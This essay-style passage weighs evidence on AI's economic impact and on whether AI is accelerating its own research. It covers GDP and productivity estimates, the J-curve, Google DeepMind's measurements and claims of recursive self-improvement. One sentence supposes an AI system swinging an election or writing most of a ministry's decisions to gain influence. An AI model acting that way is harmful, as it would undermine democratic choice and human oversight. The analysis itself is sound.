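In November 2026, while AI systems were producing proofs of major results in mathematics, the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data centre construction had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. He put the combined effect of the construction and the accompanying stock market boom at about 0.6 percent.

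Furman's 0.3 percent is an estimate of the effect of spending on data centres, which he simulated with the Federal Reserve's economic model. The figure is small mainly because most of the equipment is imported, and it would have been the same if the data centres had stood idle once built. Because Furman left out any gains from people working better with AI, the figure doesn't show, even alongside the proofs, that great knowledge has little effect on the world. He thinks such gains are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

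Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth appeared small so far, and that a recent improvement probably had older causes. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The economists did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it can't reflect what firms have done with the models released since.

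Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford thinks AI is already raising American productivity. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he put productivity growth at about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He explains the earlier lack of gains with what he calls the productivity J-curve. Companies that adopt a major technology first spend time and money on training and reorganising, so measured productivity falls before it rises. He thinks the United States is now leaving that early phase. The Decoder says that spending on data centres could account for much of the growth, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

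The J-curve is a good reason not to judge AI by weak early productivity figures. It is less useful as evidence that large gains are coming, because a disappointing technology would also produce weak figures in its early years. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings. AI may spread faster because firms can use it on computers they already have, but reorganising a hospital or a ministry still requires people to meet and agree on changes.

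The proofs and the productivity figures also cover very different kinds of work. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, and companies choose which problems to attempt and announce the successes. GDP includes haircuts, rents and bus journeys, where AI has changed little. Most of the economy falls between these extremes, so comparing a famous proof with a national average reveals little about how fast AI is advancing in a field such as accountancy.

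GDP is a poor measure of power. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography prompted the NSA to seek a pause within months, but added nothing noticeable to the country's output. A system that swung an election or wrote most of a ministry's decisions could also gain great influence without affecting productivity. So the economists' findings support the sceptic's claims about growth much more than those about control.

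### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies' own research is a better place to look for the start of a software explosion. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior staff. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but people had to correct about 88 percent of code changes. Agents handled 11.9 percent of changes entirely in September, up from 7.5 percent in April.

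The company also tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. Since April the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The index was too noisy to distinguish a speed-up of that size from chance, so the result doesn't rule one out. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

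Jones's formula suggests why a real speed-up might be hard to see at this stage. If AI had taken over 12 percent of researchers' tasks, and machines were no more productive than before, research would go about 9 percent faster. The actual speed-up could be smaller, because code changes are only one part of research and people remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had failed. It could also be larger if AI saves time on changes that people still have to correct.

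An older Google result shows how a large gain in one part of a system can produce only a small gain overall. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that in 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent, made a key component of the Gemini system 23 percent faster. Google said at the time that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The component must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

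Google DeepMind's public account had changed by the end of November. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the company in August, credited the faster pace of new models to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors. Xataka notes that he didn't explain how the company does this. He also attributed much of the improvement to investments and decisions from six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change.

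The two statements can both be true. AI can help with many parts of the work without making the whole process measurably faster, and the October report covered only the period up to Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also talking about later models. He also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic, since Mint reports that investors were worried about Alphabet's plan to spend about $205 billion in 2026. The October report is stronger evidence because it includes a method and numbers, but it may already be out of date. If decisions take six or seven months to affect a finished model, help that AI gave researchers in September 2026 would appear in the models of spring 2027.

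Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind interviewed for an October report by Gladstone AI thought that recursive self-improvement would begin in earnest within three to 12 months unless governments slowed it down. They know their own systems better than any outside economist does, but they were forecasting growth in the systems' abilities. Training models gives them no special insight into how quickly a hospital, a power company or a parliament will act on the models' output.
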